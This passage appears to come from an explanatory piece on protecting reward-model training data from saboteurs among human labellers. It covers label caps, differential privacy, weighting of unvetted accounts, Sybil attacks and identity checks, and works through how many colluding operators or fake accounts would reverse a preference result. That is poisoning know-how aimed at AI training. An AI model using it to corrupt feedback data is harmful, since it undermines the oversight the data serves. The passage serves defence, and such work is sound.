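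The annotators' consistency also varied gradually, with no clear split between good and bad annotators, and age, education, politics and other traits predicted almost none of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves the reward model. They recommend asking each annotator at least 15 to 20 questions twice to help identify people who answer at random, but a saboteur who follows a fixed rule would pass this test more easily than many honest people.

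### Limiting influence

Engineers can limit any operator's influence without deciding who is honest. The simplest way is to cap the number of labels each person can give. In the earlier example, five very active Byzantine operators supplied about 34% of the labels. A cap of 100 labels per person reduces their share to 5%. However, the cap also reduces the influence of an honest person who has done a lot of careful work.

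A cap works better if it applies to each topic separately. Suppose a topic has 100 comparisons and honest operators prefer the better answer 73% of the time. Without a cap, a single operator who supplied 32 of the labels could be expected to reverse the result. With a cap of two labels per operator, the same attack takes 16 operators.

Caps treat honest dissenters and liars the same way. If the travel site lets each person give one rating and takes the ordinary average, the eight wheelchair users lower the score from 7 to 6.52, and eight saboteurs could do the same. The engineers accept that much possible damage to hear the minority. This is reasonable when the scale is limited and the harm is small, but less so if a few false votes could make a model reveal dangerous information.

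Differential privacy provides a more general limit. It is mainly meant to hide whether a particular person's data was used in training. It adds enough randomness that including one person's data multiplies the probability of any result by at most $e^{\rho}$, where the engineers choose ρ. For *g* people, the limit is $e^{g\rho}$. If ρ is 0.1, ten colluders can raise the chance of a bad result from 0.1% to at most 0.27%, while fifty could raise it to as much as 15%.

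The randomness can overturn the result of a small group's vote. Suppose each person votes once on a topic, and the learner protects the margin of victory by adding standard Laplace noise with a typical size of 1/ρ, or ten votes. The noise reverses a 73 to 27 result (a margin of 46) about 0.5% of the time, but it reverses a 7 to 3 result (a margin of 4) about a third of the time, even when everyone is honest.

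Engineers can also give less weight to operators they haven't vetted. Suppose 100 vetted operators favor the better of two answers by 73 to 27, and the learner caps the combined weight of all unvetted accounts at that of 25 vetted operators. Even if 10,000 unvetted accounts vote for the worse answer, the better one wins by 73 to 52. The cap fails when vetted operators are more evenly divided. If they split 61 to 39, the worse answer would win by 64 to 61. The cap also weakens the votes of honest newcomers, since each of the 10,000 accounts would have only 1/400 of a vetted operator's vote.

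### One person with many accounts

If one person can open 16 accounts, that person can carry out the attack that needed 16 people. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur of Microsoft Research showed that a computer network without a trusted authority to certify identities can prevent one person from posing as many only under unrealistic assumptions.

For example, a network might require every account to solve a puzzle at the same time, so that nobody can run two accounts on one computer. But the puzzle has to be easy enough for the honest participant with the least computing power, so someone with 100 times as much can pass as 100 people. If accounts vouch for one another, someone with enough false accounts can use them to vouch for more.

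There is evidence that people on survey platforms can already do this. The Association for Psychological Science reports that a researcher on Jaffe and colleagues' study found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold MTurk worker IDs. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 40.8% of MTurk respondents came from closely related internet addresses, while none on Prolific did. This might reflect coordination, but some of these respondents might be separate people who share a network.

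The defences differ in how much they depend on knowing that each account belongs to a different person.

| Defence | Does it need verified identity? | Cost to honest contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Random audits | Not to find false labels, but a banned operator can return with a new account | Auditors may overrule unusual opinions |
| Trimmed mean | Yes, since extra accounts can exceed the trimmed share | Small minorities may lose all influence |
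| Cap on labels per person | Yes | People who contribute a lot lose influence |
| Differential privacy for each person | Yes | Noise can drown out small groups |
| Cap on the total weight of unvetted accounts | Only for the vetted group | Newcomers have little influence |

*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that survey platforms such as Prolific and CloudResearch are harder to infiltrate because they keep a persistent identity for each respondent and look for coordinated activity. Two of the five authors have worked for or advised Prolific. CloudResearch says one of its services requires a government ID and a matching selfie before anyone can take a survey.

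Identity checks like these exclude honest people who lack the right documents. They may also discourage anyone who fears that an employer or a government could connect their name to their answers. People with unpopular opinions may have the most to lose, so the checks can reduce dissent before the learner has collected any labels. A separate organisation could check the documents and give the engineers only a code for each person. The engineers could then enforce caps and compare records without knowing anyone's name, but operators would have to trust that organisation to keep the link between names and codes secret.

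Even a perfect identity check proves only that an account belongs to one real person. That person can still lie, sell access to the account or paste in a language model's answers. But the check forces an attacker who needs 16 votes to recruit 15 other people, any of whom might report the plan.
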